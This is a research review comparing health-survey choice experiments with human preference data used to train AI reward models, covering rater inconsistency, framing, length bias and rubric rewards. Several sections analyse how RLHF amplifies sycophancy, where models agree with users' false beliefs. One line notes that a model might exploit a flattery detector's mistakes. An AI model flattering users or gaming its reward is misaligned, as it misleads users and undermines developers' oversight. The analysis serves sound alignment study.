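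Which option is plainly better also depends on the respondent's values. Some people take a high price as a sign of quality, so they may choose the more expensive of two treatments that otherwise look identical. In an equity survey, a person may reject an option that gives everyone more health because it gives the rich the most. Researchers who exclude such answers as mistakes remove the strongest egalitarians from their sample and underestimate how egalitarian the public is.

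Dropping people who change their answer to a repeated question causes a different bias, even if everyone is equally careful. Suppose half of the respondents are indifferent between the two options, and the other half prefer the first by 2.2 units, so they choose it 90% of the time. The indifferent half give the same answer twice 50% of the time, and the others 82% of the time. The exclusions therefore remove more of the indifferent people, so the share with a strong preference rises from 50% to 62%, and the average difference in value rises by about a quarter, from 1.1 to 1.4 units.

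Excluding respondents changes the results of some studies but not others. Chechulina and colleagues describe one study whose results changed when the researchers removed people with no real preference. In another, removing people who seemed confused or disengaged changed the size of every coefficient, but few of the changes were statistically significant and they followed no clear pattern. A third gave similar results with and without inconsistent respondents. The safer course is to keep everyone in the main analysis, report the results both ways, and use a model that gives erratic answers less influence.

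### Ignored attributes and tired respondents

*Attribute Processing in Choice Experiments* (Howard and Salkeld, 2011) points out that analysts usually assume people weigh every attribute of every option. Attribute non-attendance occurs when a respondent ignores an attribute. The hospital patients, for example, would accept a week's wait for 2.5 more percentage points of treatment success. If half of them skip the row about waiting, the average weight on a week falls by about half, and the apparent trade-off drops to about 1.25 points. The hospital would then spend too little on shortening its waiting list.

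But if those patients skipped the row because they don't mind waiting, 1.25 is the right average. Eye-tracking helps a little to tell the two cases apart. In the thesis on breast screening, women looked at the attributes most of the time. However, that survey had only three attributes, and a person can read a number without using it. A researcher could also include a question with an extremely long wait. People who skipped the row to save effort may notice the long wait and change their choice, while those who don't mind waiting will not.

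Framing can make people rely on a single attribute. In the Dutch survey, people based their choices on survival alone significantly more often than on mortality alone. Someone who does this may be simplifying the task, or may believe that nothing else could make up for a lower chance of survival. The same ambiguity arises in equity surveys when someone always picks the most equal option, however much it reduces total health. None of the equity studies that assessed validity explicitly examined whether respondents were willing to make trade-offs at all.

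If fatigue only makes people commit more random errors, the scale parameter falls but the trade-offs stay the same. A 20% fall in the scale reduces the information in a close comparison by 36%, so the researcher needs more answers but can still reach the right result. If fatigue makes people skip attributes, the trade-offs become wrong, and more answers won't correct them.

Randomising the order of questions prevents fatigue from affecting the same questions every time and lets researchers compare early answers with late ones. The two equity studies that varied question order found no significant effect, which is mildly reassuring. Researchers can also check for fatigue by repeating an early question at the end, but people may answer differently because they have become better at the task, not because they are tired.

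### Groups that differ in consistency

Suppose a survey finds that patients put weights of 1 and 2 on two attributes, while their caregivers put weights of 0.5 and 1 on them. Both groups would give up two units of the first attribute for one unit of the second, so they may have the same values, and the caregivers may just choose less consistently.

Wright, Vass and colleagues warn in a systematic review, *Accounting for Scale Heterogeneity in Healthcare-Related Discrete Choice Experiments*, that differences in how consistently people choose may account for a significant amount of the variation between groups in these experiments.

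The Swait-Louviere test separates the two explanations. The researcher first fits a model to each group, then fits one model to both groups together. The joint model uses the same weights for everyone but multiplies all the caregivers' weights by a single number, λ. She tries many values of λ and keeps the one that fits best. In this example, λ = 0.5 reproduces both sets of weights exactly. If the caregivers' weights had been 1 and 1, no value of λ would have reproduced both sets.

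To judge the fit, she compares log-likelihoods, which measure how probable each model makes the observed choices. Suppose the separate models have a combined log-likelihood of −1,100 and the joint model has −1,101. The separate models use four numbers and the joint model uses three, and the usual threshold for one extra number is 3.84. Twice the difference in log-likelihood is only 2, so she has no good evidence that the groups' values differ. In the second step, she sets λ to 1, which assumes equal consistency. If the log-likelihood drops to −1,120, twice the difference is 38, and she concludes that one group is less consistent. If the first step had shown different values, she would have stopped, because she could no longer tell how much of the difference came from consistency.

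*Taste or Scale?* (2026) demonstrates the test on simulated choices by 500 patients and 500 caregivers, each of whom chose three times between two cancer treatments and no treatment. The two groups were simulated with the same values but different consistency. The test correctly showed no significant difference in values (test statistic 7.87) and detected the difference in consistency (test statistic 134).

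The paper also compares willingness to pay, in which the scale cancels out. None of the differences between the groups was significant, but the estimates were imprecise. Patients' estimated willingness to pay for an extra month of life was about 8,000 Canadian dollars lower than caregivers' (p = 0.054), although the true difference in the simulated data was zero. With real respondents, a researcher who saw that result could easily have accepted a false difference or dismissed a real one. One simulated dataset also cannot show how often the test gives the wrong result.

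The same test can help with framing, by treating the people who saw each version as separate groups. If a confusing format only makes people less consistent, one value of λ should account for the difference between the groups. In the Australian results on cancer screening, the wording changed willingness to pay. A change in consistency alone can't explain this, because willingness to pay is a ratio and would have stayed the same.

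## Do the data behind reward models have the same faults?

Health economists know about the faults in their surveys because they repeat some questions and randomly vary the wording of others. Widely used AI preference datasets rarely allow such checks, since the same person almost never judges the same answer twice. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found two datasets that allow at least a rough check. They conclude that many of the judgments developers collect don't reflect genuine preferences, and they want developers to identify the ones that do before debating how to combine them.

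### One person, two scores

In PRISM, which includes the question about South Africa's president, people score chatbot answers on a scale up to 100. In PluriHarms, 100 people rate from 0 to 100 how harmful requests to a chatbot are. Ghafouri and colleagues used a small language model to turn each prompt into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and treated prompts with similar embeddings as similar in meaning. They counted how often the same person's scores for two similar items differed by at least 15 points. This happened in 136 of 683 pairs (20%) in PRISM and 240 of 673 (36%) in PluriHarms.

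Many of these differences may be reasonable, because the prompt and the answer were both identical in only 65 of the 136 PRISM pairs. In the rest, someone may have scored two different answers to the same question, and a better answer should get a higher score. An appendix gives a much higher rate for PRISM, 54.9% of 43,933 pairs, but people in PRISM score several models' answers to each prompt, so most of these pairs probably contain different answers.

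The 673 PluriHarms cases come from just seven pairs of prompts. In four of those pairs, Ghafouri and colleagues themselves considered one prompt more harmful than the other. For example, asking what personal details a school keeps about its pupils is more intrusive than asking how it records grades.

The other three pairs give a cleaner test, because both prompts make the same request in different words. In 16.7% of 281 pairs of ratings, the two ratings differed by more than 30 points. The share was 5% for questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, 22% for questions about finding security flaws in an app, and 24% for requests to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls. One person rated one version of the reactor request 100 and the other 0.

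The two app prompts averaged 48 and 49, so people's differences cancelled out, and a developer could deal with them by collecting more ratings. The reactor prompts, however, averaged 80 and 65, and more ratings would not close that gap. But one researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and the reactor prompts arguably aren't. Ignoring alarms to increase reactivity quickly sounds like sabotage, while maximising power output sounds more like recklessness. Nobody in PluriHarms rated the same prompt twice, so it is unclear how much one person's two ratings of the same prompt would differ.

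### Four kinds of answer

Ghafouri and colleagues looked more closely at 44 cases in which a PRISM participant's scores for the same answer, from the same model and to the same prompt, differed by at least 15 points. They sorted these cases into four types.

| Type | Example of one person's scores | Cases | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the person has no opinion but answers anyway | 10, 50 and 100 for a polite reply to "Hello" | 25 | Exclude or give less weight |
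| Constructed preference: the person forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | 87 and 54 for a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 14 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artefact: the person misreads the task or the text | 47 and 1 for a reply that only repeats the prompt | 4 | Fix the task or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference that has not settled | 63 and 85 for a reply that agrees with a political statement | 1 | Use for training |

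The idea of a non-attitude comes from the political scientist Philip Converse, who reported in 1964 that many people answered the same political question almost at random when researchers asked it again months later. Constructed preferences are more informative. The person who gave the scores of 87 and 54 may have valued balance on one occasion and disliked evasiveness on the other, and both could matter to her.

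The sorting depends heavily on the researchers' judgment. They called a case a non-attitude when they could think of no preference that would explain the scores, so unsurprisingly all 18 cases of greetings, thanks and similar exchanges fell into that group. Only four of the 44 cases involved questions of value, and none of those was a non-attitude. The cases show that some people score greetings erratically, which hardly matters for alignment, but they are much weaker evidence about the value judgments that worry Ghafouri and colleagues most. Because the researchers selected the cases for being inconsistent, the counts also don't show how common each type is overall.

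Consistency checks also miss raters who understand the task differently from one another. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another comforting, and both can apply their own meaning reliably. Something similar may have happened in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), where people rated the similarity of chatbot answers on a five-point scale. No rating moved by more than one point when people saw a pair again in reverse order, but different people's ratings of similarity in meaning had a correlation of only 0.445.

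### Removing the least consistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues tested whether inconsistent raters change the overall verdict in PluriHarms. For each person, they compared how much the ratings varied within a topic, such as self-harm, with how much they varied across randomly chosen prompts. The less consistent half, whose ratings varied more within topics, gave harm ratings 13.2 points lower on average. The researchers then dropped this half and took majority votes among five people at a time. They report that 18.6% of prompts switched between harmful and not harmful.

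The 13.2 points are the gap between the two halves, though the paper describes them as the effect of filtering. Dropping one half would move the average by only about 6.6 points. Some of the switched labels may also be due to chance. An appendix reports 17 switches when only the more consistent half voted and 11 when only the less consistent half did, but no comparison with a random half.

The consistency measure is also questionable. Suppose Ana rates three prompts about drugs 90, 50 and 10, because one asks for a recipe, one asks about doses and one asks about history. Ben rates all three 90. The measure treats Ana as less consistent because her ratings vary more within the topic, although she might give the same ratings tomorrow. Ben also looks stricter, so part of the link between consistency and strictness may come from people like Ana, who distinguish between prompts on the same topic.

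Age, education, politics and other traits explained little of the inconsistency, so a developer could not avoid it by recruiting different people. Ghafouri and colleagues did not train a reward model on the filtered ratings and leave open whether filtering would improve one.

### Could better statistics solve the problem?

Random utility models allow for inconsistent answers, and a developer could give each rater a separate scale parameter. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this approach for constructed preferences. Someone who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, and training can use it. But the model can't distinguish that person from someone whose choice follows the wording of the prompt, and it has no category for people with no opinion. It also assumes that errors have no direction. Ghafouri and colleagues dispute this assumption because they found that less consistent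 people give more lenient harm ratings, but that finding depends on the questionable measure.

They also argue that errors people share don't average out in large datasets, as the reactor prompts may illustrate. They don't think inattention explains all the inconsistency, because people who pass attention checks are also inconsistent, and inconsistency depends on the content and wording of the prompt. Repeating 5% of the items would add about 5% to the budget, which seems a low price for learning how reliable the data are.

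They concede more on two other objections. They agree that developers may come to rely less on human feedback, although it remains central to safety training and evaluation. They also agree that nobody knows how common these problems are in the data behind real products, or how much the problems affect the finished models.

### Are comparisons more reliable?

Both datasets in this study contain ratings, while reward models usually learn from comparisons. Comparisons should avoid some of the faults of ratings. If someone scores everything 20 points lower on Tuesday than on Monday, she may still choose the same answer from a pair.

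People still change their minds about comparisons. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged pairs of chatbot answers twice, three days apart, and preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 74% when they had first called one answer "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better". The overall rate is close to the 71% in the Global Burden of Disease survey. With so few comparisons, the true rate could be below 60% or close to 80%, and the difference between strong and weak preferences could be due to chance.

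Experts disagree with one another about as often. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of AI-written research reports. Any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time. Their agreement was 0.50 on law and regulation but only 0.35 on the arts, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If people contradict themselves nearly as often as they contradict each other, much of the disagreement may be noise rather than differences in taste. Only asking the same person the same question again can show how much.

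The paper treats 71.4% as a practical upper limit on the accuracy of a model trained on these judgments, but the limit is higher. All three experts agreed on 57.8% of the pairs and presumably split two to one on the rest, so a model that always chose the majority answer would match about 86% of individual judgments.

Average preferences can be stable even when individuals' preferences are not, as in the OPUF health surveys. *LLMAdBench* (2026) collected comparisons of chatbot answers that contained advertisements in different places. When the researchers repeatedly split the data into random halves, the two halves gave almost the same overall preferences, with a reliability of about 0.97. This suggests that random noise had little effect on the averages, but it can't rule out bias, because both halves would share any bias in the data.

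In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested how firmly people hold their preferences. Fifty people chose between chatbot answers and then explained some of their choices. In 200 cases, the page showed them the answer they had rejected but described it as their choice. They objected in only 9% of these cases. One participant had picked an answer that linked Lucifer's title "morning star" to Venus. The page then showed the other answer, which wrongly calls Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

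The swap came after the choice, so this doesn't show that the original choices were wrong. Some explanations even fitted the answer the person had really picked. But a developer who asks raters to justify their choices can't take a fluent justification as proof of a firm preference. Wu's participants also agreed with the existing labels in Anthropic's HH data only 56% of the time, when chance agreement would be 50%. When Anthropic built that dataset in 2022, its researchers agreed with its raters 63% of the time.

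The format of the question matters too. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) collected both ratings and comparisons and used each kind to train a system that picks the best of several answers. When people evaluated the results by comparison, the system trained on comparisons beat the original model by 11.2 percentage points, and the one trained on ratings beat it by 5.3. When people evaluated by rating, the leads were 4 and 5 points, respectively. The better way to collect feedback therefore depended on how the researchers measured success.

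### Who should get the kidney?

Moral comparisons come closest to the value judgments that AI developers need. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. Other researchers have used similar questions to help design algorithms that match donors with patients. Participants answered in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the comparisons appeared in every session, with the patients and their features in a new order each time.

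When nearly everyone favoured the same patient, people gave the same answer about 99% of the time. On controversial pairs, they went against their own usual choice 10% to 18% of the time. This measure makes people look more consistent than a simple repeat would, because someone who goes against her usual choice 14% of the time gives the same answer twice only about 76% of the time.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues ran a larger version in *Moral Change or Noise?*. They analysed only the 404 of 1,410 initial participants who completed at least three valid sessions, so the results describe unusually persistent people. On average, these participants changed 6% to 20% of their answers, changing more when the choice involved more trade-offs. People who took longer to decide also tended to be less consistent, which suggests that difficulty explains at least some of the changes.

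Some participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case a developer should prefer their later answers, or they may have got tired, in which case the earlier answers are better. The choices alone don't show which explanation is right, and Keswani and colleagues recommend asking people for their reasons as well. Wu's experiment suggests those reasons would need checking too.

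Keswani and colleagues also trained models of individual participants on their choices. These models made errors 16 percentage points more often for the least stable group than for the most stable. Some of this difference is unavoidable, since no model can reliably predict an answer that the person would not reliably repeat. Predictions for the least stable group also tended to get worse with time after training. The choices were about hypothetical patients described by eight features. Chatbot answers are longer and less orderly, so people's moral judgments about them may be even less stable.

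### Order, length and flattery

Wu describes a 1970s experiment in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and none mentioned position as a reason. Position seems to affect people less when they compare chatbot answers. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), the order was random and people chose the second answer almost exactly half the time. Some may favour the first answer and others the second, but this would add noise to the pooled data without biasing the data towards either position.

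Answer order affects AI judges even more. In the same study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the second answer more than 60% of the time. The judges in *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test, leaned towards the first answer. When the researchers swapped the order, the judges kept their verdict in only 64.8% of comparisons on average. Replacing people with AI therefore does not remove the problem, although a developer can cheaply show an AI judge both orders and discard verdicts that change.

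Raters choose longer answers somewhat more often than shorter ones. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) describes this tendency as consistent but modest, and finds that sentiment and politeness also have only limited influence. A preference for length isn't always a mistake, because a longer answer may contain more useful detail. Attempts to weaken the link between length and reward, cited in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people favoured the longer answer.

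Reward models can have a length bias that doesn't match the raters'. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five of them on correct and incorrect solutions to maths problems. An older model, DeBERTa, picked the correct solution 84% of the time when it was wordy but only 50% of the time when it was concise. The other four did better when the correct solution was concise. One of them picked it 81% of the time when it was concise and 56% when it was wordy, so its developers may have overcorrected. Part of the bias may not come from human judgments. Wu trained a reward model on labels that contained no information, and its scores still had a correlation of 0.39 with length.

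A preference for flattery is harder to defend than a preference for length. Sharma and colleagues found that people are more likely to prefer answers that match the user's beliefs, even after accounting for truthfulness. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) suggests that raters may like answers that seem supportive, or may share the user's mistake. If they often share it, the bias should be strongest when people judge answers to their own prompts, but Shapira and colleagues have not tested this. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes checking whether a rater's momentary state also affects which answers they prefer.

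### The two fields compared

| Fault | Health surveys | AI preference data |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Changes answers, in no fixed direction | Changes answers, though few studies test it |
| Format of the question | Standard gambles usually give higher values than time trade-offs | Ratings and comparisons can favour different models |
| Inconsistency | 71% to 81% of answers stay the same when repeated | 68%, in a test with ten people |
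| Use of the scale | Some people use much more of it than others | Raters disagree about grades such as "much better"; plain comparisons avoid this |
| Hypothetical setting | Rewards for honesty made no difference, but forecasts of real choices have a mixed record | None of these studies tests it |
| Length and flattery | No close match, because a table of attributes has neither | Found in both human judgments and reward models |

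Most of the evidence on wording in AI comes from the few PluriHarms prompts, although Wu also cites work in which small changes to wording or display shifted raters' preferences. The hypothetical setting is the least explored fault in AI. Raters read real answers, but an answer that looks good to them may not help the user they are judging for.

### How training enlarges a small bias

If framing raises the weight on waiting time by 10%, a hospital overestimates the importance of waiting by 10%. That may lead to some wrong decisions, but the error stays the same size. In RLHF, the error can grow because training searches for answers with high rewards, including those that benefit from a bias.

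Shapira and colleagues work out how large the effect is from the formula behind DPO, in which τ sets the strength of the KL penalty. Suppose a user states a false belief, and every answer that agrees with it gets a reward Δ higher than every answer that corrects it. Then

odds of agreeing after training = odds before training × exp(Δ/τ)

If raters prefer the agreeing answer 55% of the time, Δ is log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. A model that agreed with the false belief 20% of the time before training would then agree 23% of the time with τ at 1, 65% with τ at 0.1, and 93% with τ at 0.05. The raters' bias is only five percentage points in every case. Lowering τ weakens the KL penalty, which makes the model follow all its rewards more closely, including the biased ones.

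Random errors do much less harm. They shrink the differences in reward, and a developer can compensate by lowering τ. When Wu flipped 10% of the labels in a dataset at random, a reward model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. Halving the average difference in reward took 16% flipped labels in a small model and 33% in a larger one. Flipping the labels on the closest 30% of comparisons did far more damage than flipping those on the clearest 30%. This is a concern because people are also least consistent on hard comparisons.

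A developer might not notice the damage from flipped labels. Labels contain no information when half of them are flipped, and using Wu's reward model trained on such labels to pick the best of up to 64 answers worked no better than picking at random. Yet the model's score for the chosen answer rose with the number of answers.

Whether training increases flattery depends on how strongly raters prefer it, as well as how often. Suppose raters prefer the answer that agrees with a false belief 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where the belief is dangerous. They prefer the agreeing answer in 54% of all comparisons. But when the log odds are averaged, the strong preference for correction in the tenth pair outweighs the weak preferences for agreement in the other nine. Correcting answers therefore get a slightly higher average reward, and gentle training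 makes the model agree less. Stronger training depends more on the highest-scoring answers, so a few very appealing flattering ones could reverse this.

Shapira and colleagues tested these ideas on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and public reward models scored them all. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on 30% to 40% of the prompts. Picking the highest-scoring of several new answers increased flattery on those prompts and reduced it on the others. The increase grew with the number of answers to choose from.

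The experiment supports the account of how training enlarges a bias, but it doesn't show that human raters caused the bias. The reward models may instead have failed to recognise some correct answers, a problem that better raters would not fix.

One remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty that stops flattery from growing, but a developer would need a reliable way to detect such answers, and the model might learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. Another remedy is retraining on counterexamples, which reduced the average miscalibration of reward models by 6.9% in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025). Both remedies require the developer to know about the bias beforehand, and *Reward Bias Substitution* warns that correcting one bias can redirect training towards others.

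## Can an AI answer be described by attributes?

In a discrete choice experiment (DCE), the researcher decides exactly how two treatments differ. Two chatbot answers can differ in accuracy, length, tone, layout and many smaller ways that nobody has fully listed.

Suppose a user asks when the Berlin Wall fell. One answer is "1991". The other gives the right date, 9 November 1989, and adds that crowds gathered after an official mistakenly announced that East Germans could cross immediately. If 88% of raters choose the second answer, its advantages are worth 2 units in total under the logistic formula. Accuracy could account for both units, or accuracy and length could account for 1 each. To separate them, the developer can also compare a bare "1989" with a detailed answer that gives the wrong year. If 73% choose "1989", accuracy is worth 1 unit more than length, so accuracy is worth 1.5 and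 length 0.5. But the longer answers also explain what happened, so the 0.5 may reflect how much raters value the explanation rather than the length.

### Asking about principles instead of texts

A developer can avoid this problem by asking people how an AI system should behave, without showing them its answers. Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025) did this in *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, using a DCE with 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia. They took 11 principles from a review of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines. Each person imagined using AI for medical treatment, a loan application or education, then chose 11 times between two systems, each with four of the principles.

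Privacy had the largest average weight (0.23), followed by fairness (0.18) and transparency (0.16), all measured relative to solidarity, which came last. These weights are small, in that only 56% of people would choose a system that offers privacy over an otherwise identical one that offers solidarity. A latent class model showed strong disagreement between people that the averages hide.

| Group | Share of people | Privacy | Avoiding harm | Fairness | Responsibility |
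|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy-centric | 13% | 1.57 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| Balanced moderates | 32% | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| Ethically disengaged | 47% | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Safety-conscious | 8% | 0.67 | 2.08 | 0.54 | 0.71 |

In the privacy-centric group, 83% would choose privacy over solidarity. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the disengaged group may trust institutions to oversee AI, since responsibility was the only principle that clearly mattered to them. But the group's near-zero weights on the other principles could also come from people clicking at random. The survey generated every question at random, so it had no planned repeated questions that researchers could use to distinguish indifference from carelessness.

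The setting mattered too. Avoiding harm gained weight in medicine, and fairness became the most important principle for loans. Chinese respondents gave most principles less weight than other respondents did. Less consistent answers would shrink all the weights by the same proportion, so they probably don't explain the whole difference. The Chinese weight on privacy was a third of the overall average, while the weight on transparency was four fifths.

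The model assumes that the principles don't interact, although Carroll and colleagues point out that a breach of privacy can itself cause harm. They also described every principle positively, so the survey can't show how people would react to a system that violates one. Knowing how much weight people give to privacy also doesn't settle how an AI should answer a particular request. If a woman asks a chatbot to find her ex-husband's new address because she is worried about their children, somebody still has to decide what respect for privacy requires.

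### Labelling answers that already exist

Developers also have large collections of answers that people have already judged, and software can label these with attributes. In *Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment*, Kyrychenko, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025) labelled the answers in 7,960 conversations from PRISM. They used Google's Perspective API, a tool for assessing online comments, to estimate the probability that each answer showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity, reasoning and nuance. They then tested which qualities predicted the answer people scored highest.

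Reasoning and nuance best predicted the top score. Because the two usually occurred together, Kyrychenko and colleagues multiplied them into a single variable, so the results don't show which one people liked. They report that a rise of ten percentage points in this variable increases the odds of the top score by 18%. That figure is a tenth of the effect of going from 0 to 100%, but effects on odds multiply in a logistic model, so they can't be divided this way. Their coefficient of 1.036 implies an increase of about 11%. The same correction gives 8% for conversations on topics of the user's choice, 14% for values and 16% for controversial subjects.

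The regression left out length and accuracy. If well-reasoned answers also tend to be longer and more often right, some of the apparent value of reasoning is due to their length and accuracy, as in the Berlin Wall example. Length is easy to measure by counting words, but measuring accuracy would require someone to check the facts.

The labels can also mislead. In controversial conversations, answers the software labelled toxic were more likely to get the top score, yet across all conversations answers with that label scored lower on average. Toxic answers may divide opinion, or the software may wrongly label frank discussion of an offensive subject as toxic. A researcher would have to read the answers to find out which explanation is right.

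### Letting the data suggest the attributes

A researcher who chooses the labels in advance may miss what people care about. In *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025) gave GPT-4o 18,319 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, told it which answer the user had preferred, and asked it to infer why. It produced 4,469 different reasons. The researchers grouped similar reasons and dropped the rare groups, leaving 21 categories that covered more than 89% of the reasons. The most common were clarity (in 48% of pairs), thoroughness (39%) and accuracy (29%).

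To check these reasons, 50 people each did 20 tasks in which they saw two answers, learned which one the user had preferred, and picked likely reasons from a list. They chose "other reason" only 8.35% of the time, and Vodrahalli and colleagues conclude that the categories cover more than 90% of people's real preferences. That conclusion is too strong, because the list always included a reason that GPT-4o had written for that particular pair. The raters were also guessing at a stranger's motives. People in Wu's experiment readily justified choices they hadn't made, so it isn't surprising that the raters accepted plausible reasons for someone else's.

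The categories also have no weights to show how much of one quality users would give up for another. GPT-4o explained why the winning answer won, but a user who chose a clear answer may have accepted less accuracy to get it. A category can also mean different things in different contexts. Clarity covers 474 of the original reasons, and in programming, a preference for conciseness often concerns the code itself.

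*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) estimates weights for the attributes of answers. The method turns each answer into a list of numbers and learns 32 features that describe how paired answers differ. About four of them apply to any one pair. A language model names each feature, and a regression estimates how it affects people's choices, holding length constant. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction, the features scored 0.672 on average across seven datasets. A reward model trained on the same data scored 0.766, so the features captured about two thirds of its advantage over guessing. Some of the rest probably comes from attributes the method didn't find and from the ways attributes combine.

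Where people had explained their choices, 60.4% of the explanations matched at least one feature that applied to the pair, but features that didn't apply matched 33.3% of the time. Movva and colleagues also removed questions with objectively correct answers, partly because their numerical summaries are unlikely to capture correctness. Their method would therefore struggle to find the most important difference between the answers "1991" and "1989" to a factual question, which is whether each is correct.

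The weights changed greatly with context. Flippant jokes made an answer more popular on Reddit but less popular in Anthropic's HH data. In Community Alignment, a dataset of conversations about values, emphasising sustainability lowered an answer's chance of winning by 34 percentage points. This happened because sustainability had little to do with what the users had asked, not because the raters were hostile to the environment. Three quarters of the raters described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. A reward model that learned only the weight could penalise answers for emphasising sustainability even when a user wants to know how to cut emissions.

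No method can detect a preference for an attribute that doesn't vary among the answers people judge. PRISM's answers come from 21 models and differ mostly in style and in whether the model engages with the question. Community Alignment's answers come from one model that researchers told to express diverse values, and they differ more in content. A developer can check which attributes vary before paying anyone to judge the answers.

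Features can also reveal preferences that a developer doesn't want a model to learn. Users of Chatbot Arena voted heavily against refusals, even when the other answer was unsafe. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on 1,000 of these comparisons and trained a reward model on the result. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would give 25%, and its other scores barely changed. This works well if the developer already knows what the model should refuse, but it doesn't help find out what people value, because it replaces the raters' judgment with the developer's.

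### Rewriting an answer to change one thing

Controlled rewriting comes closest to a DCE. A language model rewrites an answer to change one attribute, for example to make it friendlier, and people compare the two versions. But language models tend to change other things as well.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this with film reviews in *RATE*. They added typing errors to reviews that began with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to change only the opening so that the reviews began with a consonant. GPT-4o also corrected the spelling, and a reward model's score for one review rose from −7.6 to −5.6, which made it look as if an opening vowel lowered the score. When GPT-4o rewrote the corrected review to begin with a vowel again, the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect of an opening vowel, zero, because neither contains typing errors.

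Rewriting twice works if the unwanted changes are the same in both directions and their effects simply add to the score. It would fail if GPT-4o added caveats whenever it made an answer friendlier and removed them whenever it made one colder. Two rounds of rewriting for 25,000 reviews cost Reber and colleagues only about $60.

People can also judge the kind of pair used to measure reward models. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* used double rewriting to vary length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness, and collected three human judgments on each of 100 pairs per feature. People chose the more flattering version about half the time, while language models acting as judges chose it roughly 75% to 85% of the time.

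Some attributes are much easier to isolate than others. One of the study's examples turns a sentence about the benefits of exercise into a numbered list with almost the same content. The example for length also adds information, mentioning jogging, a daily minimum of 30 minutes and a stress hormone. A rater who prefers the longer version may want that information and not care about length.

*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) combines rewrites with natural differences between answers. The method assigns changes that all rewrites share to a separate term, which keeps them out of the estimated effects of length or confidence. Reducing five reward models' dependence on such attributes then raised accuracy by an average of 7 to 18 percentage points on three tests designed to expose superficial biases. The developer still has to name the attributes first.

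Changing one attribute at a time also hides interactions. Suppose a joke adds 1 unit of value to an answer about holiday plans and takes 1 unit off an answer about a cancer diagnosis. Over equal numbers of both, the average effect is zero, so jokes appear not to matter. Testing every pair among ten attributes would require estimating 45 interactions, each with its own rewrites and judgments.

### Turning a checklist into a reward

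Rubrics put attributes directly into training. The developer writes a list of criteria for a prompt, and an AI judge checks an answer against each one. The reward is usually the total weight of the criteria the answer meets, divided by the total weight of all the criteria. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) also describes an alternative in which the judge reads the whole list and gives a single overall score.

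The weights that a DCE would set may not matter much. *From Relevance to Utility* (2026) compared a reward model's verdicts with human verdicts on 2,000 pairs of search results. Agreement was 68.7% without a rubric and 79.3% with one. Giving every criterion the same weight lowered it only to 79.0%, whereas removing the criteria for bad features lowered it to 72.8%. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) likewise found no consistent benefit from changing how the scores are weighted and combined.

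Changing the weights can change which option wins only when the criteria conflict. If one set of search results is more useful, more recent and more authoritative than another, it wins under any positive weights. On questions of value, such as how frank to be with someone who is frightened, we ask people because the criteria conflict, and neither result provides much evidence about those cases.

Equal weights don't guarantee equal influence either, as *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out. Suppose a judge gives answers 0.9 on accuracy if they meet the criterion and 0.1 if they don't, but 0.6 or 0.4 on kindness. With equal weights, accuracy then has four times as much effect on the reward as kindness.

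Adding up scores across criteria can also rank a dangerous answer above a safer one. Suppose a user asks about stopping a medicine. A warning not to stop suddenly has a weight of 5, and four lesser criteria, such as politeness, each have a weight of 2. An answer that omits the warning but meets all four lesser criteria scores 8/13, or 62%. One that gives the warning and meets only one lesser criterion scores 7/13, or 54%. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) calls this problem compensation, and considers grouping criteria so that an answer earns credit only if it meets every criterion in a group. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a threshold, giving no reward to an answer that fails any essential criterion.

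Strict rules for combining criteria can reduce agreement with human judgments. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) tested a rule under which an answer counts as better only if it does at least as well as its rival on every criterion, so a disagreement over one minor criterion was enough to change the verdict. On one dataset, GPT-4o's correlation with human judgments was 0.536 with a single overall rubric and 0.167 with separate criteria and this rule.

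### People who don't add things up

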